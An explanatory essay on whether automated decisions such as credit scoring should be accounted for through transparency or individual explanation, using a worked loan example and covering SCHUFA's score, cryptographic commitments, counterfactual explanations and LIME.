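# Explanation or transparency: how automated decisions should be accounted for, and why "explainability" has no agreed meaning

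## What do transparency and explanation mean when a machine decides about a person?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help staff make, decisions about particular people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an agency pays a benefit or an employer interviews an applicant. Some of these systems apply rules that programmers wrote, while others use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from records of past cases. A person affected by a decision may want to know what happened, and the organisation can respond in two ways. Transparency means disclosing how the system works in general, by publishing its code, data, design or rules. Explanation means telling the person, in terms they can follow, why the system produced this result in their case. Since about 2017, many writers on law and technology have held that people who face such decisions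 need explanation more than transparency. Others would still rely mainly on disclosure or prefer another remedy. The dispute is harder to settle because researchers, standards bodies and legislators have not agreed on a meaning for "explainability", which is roughly how far anyone can explain a system.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender computes a score for each applicant:

score = 0.05 × income (in thousands of euros) − 1.0 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job − 0.5

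The lender approves the loan when the score is 0 or above. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed two payments and has spent three years in the same job. The score is 1.5 − 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.7, so the lender refuses the loan.

Under a policy of transparency, the applicant might receive the formula, the records of past borrowers from which the lender's analysts derived the weights (the training data), and an auditor's report on how often the score misjudges people. None of this is specific to the applicant. That hardly matters with a formula this short, because the applicant can put in 30, 2 and 3 and see how each number affected the score. The training data and audit report don't help with that calculation, but they would matter a lot to someone who doubted whether the weights were sound.

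An explanation starts from the individual case. The main reason for the refusal was the missed payments, which took 2.0 points off the score, more than income and job together added. With one fewer missed payment, the score would have been 0.3 and the lender would have granted the loan. A statement like this, which names a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision, is a counterfactual explanation. Other counterfactual explanations are also true here, since an income of 44,000 euros or ten years in the job would each have brought the score to exactly 0. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose among them, and the missed payments are a sensible choice because they are the only large item that lowered the score.

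SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that holds data on about 68 million people, introduced an additive score of this kind in March 2026. SCHUFA describes it as a sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, and calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. Its *payment disruption criteria* are the closest match to the missed payments in the example. Under these criteria, a person with no disruption on record gets 264 points, and a person who has had one and settled it can get as few as 100.

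Some consumers remained dissatisfied after SCHUFA published its criteria. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, draws on complaints made to advice centres between March and May 2026. People reported dropping from the top grades for no reason they could find, and said that SCHUFA answered questions about their own scores with general remarks about the procedure. One complainant could not tell which factors had caused the change or how to improve the score. Advisers selected cases they found remarkable, and vzbv warns that these do not show how common the problems are. SCHUFA advertises an explanation tool for account holders.

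Other complainants used what SCHUFA had published to challenge its scoring rules. They objected that the score takes points from people who move house or change banks, and that it rewards the age of a credit card. But people who did not understand why their own score had fallen needed to know which of the twelve criteria had lowered it and, since many of the falls came with the switch to the new system, whether anything about them had changed at all.

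### The same decision from a much larger model

Some lenders use formulas much larger than this. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model that the digital bank Nubank uses for credit decisions on more than 100 million customers. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations governed by numbers called parameters or weights, which are set during training. This network has 330 million of them. It takes in a customer's raw transactions, each turned into a short string of codes for the direction and size of the payment, the date and the words of the description. The bank combines the network's output with 291 conventional features, such as average spending and credit-bureau scores, to predict whether the customer will be seriously late on a payment six months later. The model improved a standard measure of predictive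 accuracy by 1.25%, about three times the usual gain from a successful update at Nubank.

The British fintech company Revolut has built larger models. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) reports models of up to a billion parameters, trained on 24 billion events from customers' accounts, including how customers navigated the app. The researchers tested the models on six tasks, one of which was credit scoring.

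Suppose the lender in the example replaced its formula with a model like Nubank's and published the whole thing. The parameters alone would fill 660,000 pages at 500 numbers to a page, but interpreting them would be harder than dealing with their length. Each number in the formula belongs to something with a name, such as the −1.0 weight for a missed payment, whereas the network's parameters have no such labels, and the effect of any one of them on the score depends on the values of a great many others. The applicant could enter their own data and reproduce the refusal, but still wouldn't know the reason for it. The change would affect an audit report much less, since an auditor can count errors and refusals without reading the parameters.

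Publishing the training data and code would not close the gap either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that a finished network encodes, from learning opacity, which is a failure to understand how training produced the network's weights. Designers have full access to the training process but may still not understand it. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences in the outcome, each adjustment affects the next, and training is sensitive to the data throughout. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing its sources would change how such systems learn. Their argument is conceptual and concerns neural networks, so a lender cannot use it to justify being vague about a formula with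 four numbers.

People commonly call a system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. The phrase covers several problems that need different remedies. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, describes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models that are too complex for anyone to follow and proprietary models that are closed only to people without access to them. If the lender had kept its short formula secret, the formula would have been a black box to the applicant. Publishing it would have fixed that, but publishing a network with 330 million parameters would not make the network possible to follow. The same paper cites Jenna Burrell, who counts technical illiteracy as a source of opacity alongside secrecy and complexity. Some applicants cannot read even the short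 formula and need it explained in plain language.

Systems that don't use machine learning can also be complex. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can be too much for a person to take in. They reviewed recent research on AI in government and found that 31% of the papers motivate their work with one kind of system and then study another. This mismatch can lead people to apply fears about neural networks to a simple benefits calculator, which officials could just publish.

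### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

A global explanation describes how a system behaves as a whole, such as "Each missed payment cancels out 20,000 euros of income" for the loan formula. A local explanation covers one decision, such as "You were refused this loan because of your two missed payments." Local explanations can differ from person to person even under a single fixed rule. Someone with an income of 5,000 euros, no missed payments and one year in a job scores −0.15, and the problem there is income. But the formula lowers everyone's score by the same amount for each missed payment, so a reader who understands the global explanation can work out any individual case. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network, where a missed payment may greatly affect one customer's score and barely change another's.

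With the formula, the arithmetic is the explanation. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) reports "inherently explainable", "transparent" and "interpretable" as common names for models that people can follow directly. With a network, somebody has to produce the explanation afterwards by a separate method, and this is called a post-hoc explanation. One way is to run the network repeatedly on slightly altered versions of the applicant's data and note when refusal turns into approval. Another is to build a simpler model that mimics the network's results and explain that instead. Such an explanation can be wrong about the network because it comes from a separate procedure. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the explanation matches what the system actually did.

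### Who asks, and who has to answer

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency may give a forum the information it needs, but a lender can publish its formula or explain its decisions without having to answer to any forum, so neither is enough to make it accountable.

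Bovens was writing about European public institutions, long before the current wave of AI. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) cites a survey which found that work on algorithmic accountability typically follows his definition, but the paper objects to treating any one definition as the standard. It takes an alternative from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, which allows sanctions for failing to give an account, but not for the content of the decision. A lender that promptly and truthfully explained an unfair refusal would satisfy Lindberg's definition, whereas under Bovens's, a forum could still condemn the refusal.

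In the loan case the actor is the lender. The model is the lender's tool and cannot owe anyone an answer. It may still be unclear who should account for the decision, since one firm may have built the model, another supplied the data and a third signed the refusal. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Its counterpart, the problem of many eyes, arises because different forums want different information and judge it by different standards.

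A local explanation can tell the applicant why the lender refused and what would change the answer. A court hearing the applicant's complaint would ask whether the lender broke the law in this case, for instance whether the applicant's sex, or a stand-in for it, affected the score, and whether the decision would have been the same without it. The court would also want a justification. The lender can explain the refusal by showing that missed payments lowered the score, but to justify it, the lender must also show that it was entitled to count them, which the calculation can't establish. A regulator looks at refusal rates, error rates and data quality across all applicants, so general disclosure and audits are more useful to it than any number of letters explaining individual decisions.

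An engineer wants to know whether the system works as intended, and may need details that would mean nothing to the other three. For example, Braithwaite and colleagues describe how automated checks at Nubank revealed that prepayments on instalment purchases were changing the timestamps of past transactions, which leaked future information into the records.

The applicant is the weakest of these forums. Bovens doubts that answering to clients and interest groups always amounts to full accountability, because these groups often lack the power to judge and impose sanctions. An applicant who learns the reason for a refusal can correct an error or change a habit, but will usually have to take that reason to a court or regulator to make the lender face consequences.

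### A distinction that depends on the choice of words

The sharp contrast between explanation and transparency owes much to Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists that met at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, they grant that any clarifying information can count as an explanation in everyday speech, including general instructions for baking a cake. When discussing decisions, however, they use "explanation" only for the reasons behind a specific decision, and "transparency" for a description of how the system works in general.

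An explanation in their sense should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes. The loan example already answers the first two. If a neighbour with the same two missed payments and three years in a job earned 44,000 euros and got the loan, the answer to the third would be the difference in income. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also argue that a lender could answer such questions without revealing the inner workings of its model.

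Writers in public administration make a similar distinction. Rystrøm and colleagues link transparency to democratic participation, because citizens and their representatives must be able to inspect the basis on which authority acts. They link explainability to procedural justice, because the people affected by a decision must be able to contest it. They treat accountability as a separate value.

Other work treats explanation as one part of transparency. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) describes explainability as a narrow strand of research focused on the model, while transparency also covers trade secrets, the public's understanding of data and algorithms, and the trade in personal data. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues later made explanation the first of four facets of transparency, alongside how organisations communicate what a system does, the literacy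 of the audience, and the legal balance between openness and secrecy. In this usage, telling an applicant that their application was refused because of two missed payments is a form of transparency, so it makes little sense to ask whether explanation or transparency is better.

Neither usage is wrong, and some of the disagreement over explanation and transparency is about labels. The narrower usage has the advantage of giving the formula and the reason for the refusal separate names, since a lender can supply one without the other.

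## Why was transparency found wanting?

By 2017, legal scholars had been asking for more transparency in automated processing for about twenty years. That year, in *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, challenged what they called the dominant position in the legal literature. Jenna Burrell had published another often-cited critique in 2016, and Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford followed with a third in 2018. All these authors doubted, for different reasons, that making a system visible is enough for people to understand it or hold its owner to account.

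### What publication can cure

Burrell's central point, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is that opacity takes distinct forms, each needing its own remedy. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, describes the forms. In the simplest, developers deliberately keep components such as the training data inside the organisation. In another, the reader has the components but lacks the technical knowledge to interpret them. The last affects experts too. Machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once, and Burrell sees a mismatch between this and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

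Publication directly remedies only deliberate concealment. It helps indirectly with technical illiteracy, because a consumer adviser or a journalist can read a published formula on behalf of people who can't. It does very little about the mismatch with human reasoning, since the adviser would understand a network's parameters no better than the applicant. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) concludes that secrecy can be hard to remove, and that in some cases nobody may want to remove it, but that a system equipped to explain its results could address both the illiteracy and the mismatch.

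That division does not fully hold, because a lender with something to conceal can also write a misleading explanation, and the applicant cannot check it without some disclosure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* extends Burrell's list to six forms of opacity and sets a different limit on disclosure. It finds disclosure insufficient where the governed system can adapt to the attempt to govern it, which a fixed loan formula cannot do.

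### Why reading the code is not enough

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair. One reason it may be insufficient is that people can read code and still miss its flaws. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, came from a common programming error in open-source code. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and even the best commercial tools for finding such errors missed it. Some programmers also hide misbehaviour on purpose. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest compete to write innocent-looking code that might, for example, miscount votes or skim money from transactions.

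Code reveals even less when a system uses machine learning. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain that designers choose the features that describe a case and the available classes, such as "safe" and "risky" borrowers, while a learning algorithm generates the rule that connects them. If the lender in the loan example had used machine learning to set the weight for missed payments, the training code would not contain that weight, only instructions for adjusting the weights until they fitted past borrowers. The same code would probably produce different weights if it were run on another bank's records.

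The lender could also publish the finished weights, and outsiders could then run the model on cases of their own. Kroll and colleagues grant that testing reveals things that reading does not, but it covers only the cases that somebody tries. A form with twelve questions and ten possible answers to each allows a trillion combinations. Rice's theorem adds a theoretical limit, because it shows that for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no general procedure can establish in every case whether a program has it. This rules out a universal checking tool, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if its designers planned for the proof. Kroll and colleagues' own proposal depends on this.

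Reading a published rule doesn't show whether the organisation used it or quietly used another. Checking is even harder if the program draws fresh random numbers each time, because nobody can rerun it and get the same result. A corrupt official could run it repeatedly and keep the outcome that favours a friend. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so any description of them is out of date as soon as it appears.

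Algorithms are fundamentally understandable, as Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability*. The 2017 article had already pointed out that deploying a system nobody can interpret is a design decision. An organisation that makes this decision remains answerable for it.

### Proving that the rule was followed

Kroll and colleagues use cryptography to show that disclosure is often unnecessary. They aim for what they call procedural regularity. The organisation must fix its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and apply the same rule to everyone. Each decision must be reproducible from the rule and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random choice.

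The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A lender runs the file containing its formula through a public procedure, which produces a short string of characters, called the commitment, and a secret key for opening it. The lender publishes the string, perhaps in a newspaper, so that nobody can dispute the date. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the lender has no practical way to find a different formula that fits it. If a court later demands the formula and the key, anyone it appoints can check that they match the published string.

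A sealed envelope shows nothing about a particular refusal, and a dishonest lender might have put nonsense in it. The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, deals with both problems by letting one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The lender publishes separate commitments to the rule, the applicant's data and the result, along with a proof that applying the rule to the data gives that result. The public can check the proof without seeing any of the three. If the neighbour's decision carries the same commitment to the rule, the lender used the same rule for both. A proof can also establish some properties of the rule, for instance that the score would have been the same with the applicant's gender reversed.

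"Accountable Algorithms" uses the example of the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which distributes 50,000 residence visas a year. Some would-be immigrants suspect that the US government picks the winners, and a winner may face reprisals at home as a supposed collaborator. The 2012 round at first reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Publishing everything would not have helped much, because the software apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. Applicants also don't want others to know that they applied.

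In the redesigned lottery, the State Department commits to its software long before the draw, and to the applications it receives. All the random choices follow from one starting number, the seed, which comes partly from a public ceremony or from independent organisations. The Department then proves that running the committed software on the committed applications gives the announced results. Kroll and colleagues admit that it is harder to stop an official from adding invented applicants to the pool and giving their places to favourites.

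The scheme has wider limits, most of which Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Designers have to build it in from the start. It shows that the organisation followed its rule, but a lender that committed to an unfair formula and applied it to everyone would pass. When machine learning produces the rule, policymakers must also decide which properties they want proved, and people disagree about what fairness requires. The refused applicant learns that the lender followed a rule, but not that two missed payments led to the refusal. Kroll and colleagues nevertheless call a lottery decision made this way "fully explainable", because a court or auditor could reconstruct it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues gave explanation a different meaning in the same year.

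### Seeing, understanding and the power to act

A sealed formula is of limited use unless some authority may one day demand the key. Ananny and Crawford, who list ten limits of transparency, discuss this dependence on power among other concerns. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) summarizes their argument as saying that revealing a system's parts and data is not enough to understand or govern it.

Disclosure may change nothing if nobody can act on it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose, cites Ananny and Crawford for the point that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them. Companies can use openness to relieve that pressure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) repeats the charge of "transparency-washing", in which a firm's talk of transparency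 distracts from questions about its power. In Bovens's terms, such a firm informs a forum that cannot impose consequences.

Disclosure can also do harm. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), Ananny and Crawford warn that visibility can disempower the people it exposes and strengthen untrustworthy actors. For example, a public list of the visa lottery's winners would put them at risk of the reprisals they fear.

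The quantity of disclosed material is also a problem. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) notes that transparency can shift the burden of accountability onto users, who may lack the training to understand what they receive, and that organisations can use it to obscure information deliberately. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Kroll and colleagues doubt that individuals can be that audience, because people who audit decisions about themselves will struggle with the volume of rules and cannot detect discrimination that shows up only in a comparison across many people.

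Even a capable reader may see a system without understanding it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* reports Ananny and Crawford's criticism that the transparency ideal equates seeing with knowing and assumes that a system will not change while it is being inspected. This can create false confidence. Larsson and Heintz describe Ananny and Crawford's remedy as looking across systems rather than inside them, at the connections between people and machines. For the example loan, that would mean examining where the payment records came from, who set the approval threshold and whether staff could overrule the score.

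A list like this shows how disclosure can fail, but does not measure how often it does. It also does not clearly favour explanation. Kacianka and Pretschner present contrastive explanations, such as "this is a spider because it has eight legs instead of six", as an answer to Ananny and Crawford's worry that somebody must understand what a system discloses. These explanations do answer that worry, but a letter explaining a loan decision gives the applicant no more power over the lender than a published formula does.

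### Trade secrets, gaming and private data

Organisations' most common practical reason for withholding information is commercial. A lender's formula may be a trade secret, and *Rideshare Transparency* warns that if ride-hailing firms disclosed their surge-pricing models, they could lose competitive advantages and their prices might converge. But organisations can keep information from competitors without keeping it from everyone. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes tailored disclosure, in which the most cautious option is a high-level description of the method, while auditors get the code, data and implementation details they need to reproduce results.

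Such access matters most where the stakes are high. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. Katyal also favors protecting whistleblowers so that employees can expose what companies hide as trade secrets. SCHUFA's decision to publish its twelve scoring criteria weakens the claim that a credit score must be secret to have commercial value.

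Gaming is a stronger objection, at least in some settings. If a tax authority announced which entries on a return it treats as signs of fraud, cheats would avoid those entries and the signs would stop working. Kroll and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also supply much of the reply. People can game weak proxies that are easy to change, but a signal that is hard to alter, or close to the thing it measures, is much safer to publish. Paying bills on time to raise a loan score makes someone a better borrower, while keeping an unused credit card open because the score rewards old cards may not. If an authority needs surprise, it can publish its general rule and select some cases at random, so that cheats still run a risk. Individual explanations can also be gamed, since enough letters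 explaining why people were audited would reveal the warning signs.

The privacy objection concerns the records used in training. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) warns that full disclosure of data could allow others to re-identify people even when names are removed, especially in finance and medicine. *SoK* (2023), a review of technologies that use logs to provide transparency, adds that privacy harms can be grounds for restricting transparency. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* suggests instead publishing where the data came from and how well they represent the population, which helps outsiders judge the data's quality. An organisation that cites privacy should therefore have to explain why summary statistics or a confidential audit would not be enough.

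Most of these replies defend disclosure by limiting who receives it or how much detail it gives. This works well for auditors, courts and regulators, but the applicant may get only a high-level description. SCHUFA's dissatisfied customers said they received roughly that when they asked about their own scores.

### The House of Lords prefers explainability

In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence used "intelligible AI" as its general term and put "technical transparency" and "explainability" under separate headings beneath it. The *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) reproduces the committee's recommendations in full.

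The committee concluded that full technical transparency was difficult, and possibly impossible, for some kinds of AI system, and that in many cases it would not be appropriate or helpful. It made an exception for particular safety-critical uses, where it wanted regulators to have the power to require "more transparent forms of AI", even if these were somewhat less powerful and accurate. An organisation can publish the details of any form of AI, so that phrase describes a property of the system itself. The committee therefore seems to have used "technical transparency" partly to mean that experts can follow a model, which is narrower than general disclosure.

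The committee said that the choice between transparency and explainability would depend on the context and the stakes, and that some cases might need both. In most cases, it thought explainability would be "a more useful approach for the citizen and the consumer". It also said it was unacceptable to deploy a system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". For deep neural networks, this might mean delaying some uses until researchers found a way to explain them. The recommendation did not define "full" or "satisfactory", and a short reason that satisfies an applicant will rarely explain a network fully.

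The Government was less enthusiastic in its reply. It agreed that algorithmic transparency was important, but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter the development of AI and that transparency could be prohibitively difficult in cases such as deep learning. It wanted to balance such considerations against the benefits of AI. Ministers also pointed to the Data Protection Act 2018. Where the law requires a solely automated decision, the organisation must inform the person, who has 21 days to ask for reconsideration or for a new decision with human involvement. Notice and review are useful safeguards, but neither gives the person a reason for the decision. For the time being, the Government let individual businesses decide whether to tell consumers that they were using AI.

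### Did explanation replace transparency?

In Kacianka and Pretschner's account, earlier work often saw transparency as the solution, Ananny and Crawford showed that it was not sufficient, and others then proposed contrastive explanations. However, reviews of ethics guidelines suggest that the term "transparency" remained in use. Larsson and Heintz cite a review by Jobin and colleagues from 2019, a year after the Lords report. It counted 84 guidelines on AI and found that transparency was the most common principle.

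The count covers only one moment, so it cannot show whether explainability was becoming more common, and "transparency" in a guideline may also include explanation. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and Larsson and Heintz note that its notion of transparency was wider than the one in technical research on explainability. Counting the word in academic papers would be a worse test. Larsson and Heintz did so for all disciplines and found almost 7,000 publications in 2018, but physics had the most, and there transparency usually concerns light passing through a material.

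The evidence suggests that explanation has been added to transparency rather than replacing it, and that what organisations disclose has changed somewhat. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that AI transparency efforts have moved away from focusing on the release of source code and data, partly because open-government rules had fallen short of their aims when applied to government algorithms. Britain has also kept disclosure. In a parliamentary question in November 2025, ministers were asked what transparency conditions applied when departments bought AI from private companies, and how public bodies could explain decisions to citizens when the models were proprietary. The minister Ian Murray began his answer with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for publishing information about algorithmic tools, which all government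 departments and arm's-length bodies have had to follow since February 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

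## How can a decision be explained without opening the system?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues base their case for explanation on a comparison with human decisions. A trace of the calculations inside a neural network would help a refused loan applicant no more than a trace of the neurons firing in a loan officer's brain. When a person is legally required to explain a decision, they must say whether and how particular facts affected the outcome. An investigator can find this out about a machine's decision by changing the facts and seeing whether the result changes, without looking inside the machine.

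### When people owe an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues want explanations to answer three questions that people already use to check human decisions. A list of the main factors can show that a judge in a custody case considered the child's interests. Asking whether changing one fact would have changed the decision is most useful when that fact has both proper and improper uses, as race did in US college admissions when the group was writing. Comparing similar cases tests consistency, since a bank may consider income but should not give it different weight for similar applicants.

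Explanations take time and effort, so society does not demand them for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find three conditions under which it does. First, the decision must affect someone other than the person who made it. An investor need not explain losing their own money but may have to explain losing a client's. Second, knowing about a mistake must be useful, either for compensating the victim or for making better decisions in future. Third, there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. The inputs may be inadequate, as when a lender never checked the applicant's credit report, or the result may be odd, such as different decisions for two apparently identical people. The decision-maker's position may also raise suspicion, since company directors can be tempted to profit at their shareholders' expense. These conditions are matters of degree, so society may demand an explanation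 for a serious injury even when the evidence of error is weak.

The refused loan applicant easily meets the first two conditions. The last is harder to meet, because a person with two missed payments on file may have no particular reason to suspect an error, and may need the explanation to find one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) drops this condition and proposes giving an explanation to anyone who asks, even after a favourable decision.

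In US law, the duty to explain varies widely. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel jurors to say why they believed a witness, and couples no longer have to give grounds for a divorce. The content of a legal explanation varies much less, so engineers can specify the task for a machine. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI systems, for now, to the same standard as people. Organisations would then be unable to escape a duty to explain by handing decisions to a computer, and developers would not have to produce explanations that the law does not require.

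### A second system to explain the first

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose treating the explanation system as separate from the decision system. The decision system takes an applicant's data, x, and produces a prediction, ŷ. The explanation system takes the same data and produces its own prediction, ỹ, using a rule that a person can read. The two predictions need to agree only for x and inputs close to it.

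For the example loan, the readable rule might be "At about this income and time in the job, two missed payments mean refusal and one means approval." This is correct for the applicant and people like them. It would wrongly predict refusal for someone with two missed payments who earns 60,000 euros, but the applicant does not need a rule that covers such people.

The rule must also support predictions about what would happen if a fact were different, a property that Doshi-Velez and colleagues call counterfactual faithfulness. If a lender refuses a loan because of low income and the income figure turns out to be wrong, the applicant will expect to get the loan once someone corrects it. An investigator can check whether gender influenced a decision by running the case twice, with the recorded gender changed the second time. Different results suggest that it did. The company may then want to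 trace the fault to its training data, but the law does not require an explanation that detailed. Some decisions involve too many interacting inputs for a short explanation, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues would let operators declare a small proportion of cases too complex to explain.

Since the explanation system needs only inputs and outputs, one company could specialise in explaining another's models. But the applicant cannot tell whether anyone ran the tests, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues ask for some transparency about the testing, in the form of "some kind of evidence about what queries were actually run", though they think an assurance from the designer may sometimes be enough. Designers must also store the data from each decision so that somebody can probe the decision later.

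### Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

Doshi-Velez and colleagues left the choice of method open. In the same year, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which ideally change the inputs as little as possible and leave everything else as it was.

A computer can search for that change. Let x be the applicant's data, x′ an altered version, f the model and y′ the score the applicant wants. The program looks for the x′ that minimises

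λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second, d, measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises it in steps until the score for x′ is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles training, except that the program adjusts the data instead of the model's weights.

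Everything now depends on how to measure distance, because 1,000 euros, one missed payment and one year in a job have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance between a person's value and the median, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs of |change in the input| ÷ MAD of the input

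This formula favours changing a few inputs and leaving the rest alone, which makes for a short explanation.

The applicant, who scored −0.7, could reach the passing score of 0 with 14,000 euros more income or seven more years in the job. Suppose the MAD is 10,000 euros for income and four years for time in the job. The distances are then 14,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.4 and 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75, so income is the closer change. Now suppose another lender uses the same scoring formula, but its customers have more similar incomes, with a MAD of 5,000 euros. The distance for income doubles to 2.8, and the program would select time in the job for the same applicant.

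Missed payments are harder to handle. Unless someone restricts the program to whole numbers, it will propose 1.3 missed payments, since removing 0.7 of one brings the score to exactly 0. If more than half of the lender's customers have never missed a payment, the MAD is zero and the formula cannot divide by it. The lender must then pick another scale, and that choice can determine whether the letter mentions missed payments or income.

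Wachter and colleagues met similar problems when they trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores. They looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. The first results included fractional and negative values for race. When they restricted race to the two values in the data but still measured distance without rescaling the inputs, the program proposed earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The MAD formula gave readable results. For example, one Black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction with a score of 33.5 and a different race. The results for both Black students in the sample included a change of race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

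### Who chooses which change to report?

Wachter and colleagues list three purposes of an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it and to find out what to change. One fewer missed payment and 14,000 euros more income are both true answers, but they serve these purposes differently. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, but knowing that it counted helps them contest the decision if the record is wrong. The income figure is more useful to someone who accepts the refusal and wants to apply again.

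Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals. Someone still has to choose which to include, and Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this choice gives the lender new power over the applicant. For instance, a lender that offers loans at several interest rates might describe the changes that lead to the most profitable loan.

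Advice that is true of the formula can also fail in real life, because it assumes that nothing else changes. Barocas and colleagues observe that an action someone takes to change one input often affects others. If the applicant finds a new job that pays 44,000 euros, their time in the job falls to zero and the score is 2.2 − 2.0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is another refusal. If they stay in their current job for two more years, a rise to 40,000 euros is enough.

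The lender may also have replaced its model by then. Wachter and colleagues suggest that organisations could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period. The explanation would then be something like an offer, and the applicant would no longer bear the risk that the lender changes its model.

### LIME: a simple model of one case

The method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes a different approach. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, provided that an analyst can submit inputs and see the outputs. The analyst creates many altered versions of the case, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the real case. A program then fits a simple model to these results and reports its largest weights as the explanation. In symbols, it chooses the simple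 model g that minimises

sum over altered cases z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The squared term measures the disagreement between the original model f and the simple model g. The weight π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like the real case. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and can be a strict limit on the number of inputs in the explanation.

This procedure would more or less return the loan formula, which is already a simple weighted sum. Suppose instead that another lender deducts one point for each of the first two missed payments and nothing for any after that. The applicant, who has missed two, still scores −0.7. They would score 0.3 with one missed payment and −0.7 with three. A straight line fitted to these three cases falls by 0.5 per missed payment, but one fewer missed payment would raise the score by 1.0 and one more would leave it unchanged. An applicant who relied on the line would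 add 0.5 to −0.7 and wrongly conclude that one fewer missed payment would not have secured the loan.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even close to the case, no straight line may be faithful to it. They suggest estimating the fit and showing users the estimate. Wachter and colleagues add that the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. They compare it to a driver asking the way north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. In their illustration of a model with only one input, different neighbourhoods give opposite answers about whether raising the input raises the score. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling of the altered cases as a further source of uncertainty.

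LIME was most convincing as a tool for people who build models. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that classified online posts as about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A developer who sees this knows that the data are faulty. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

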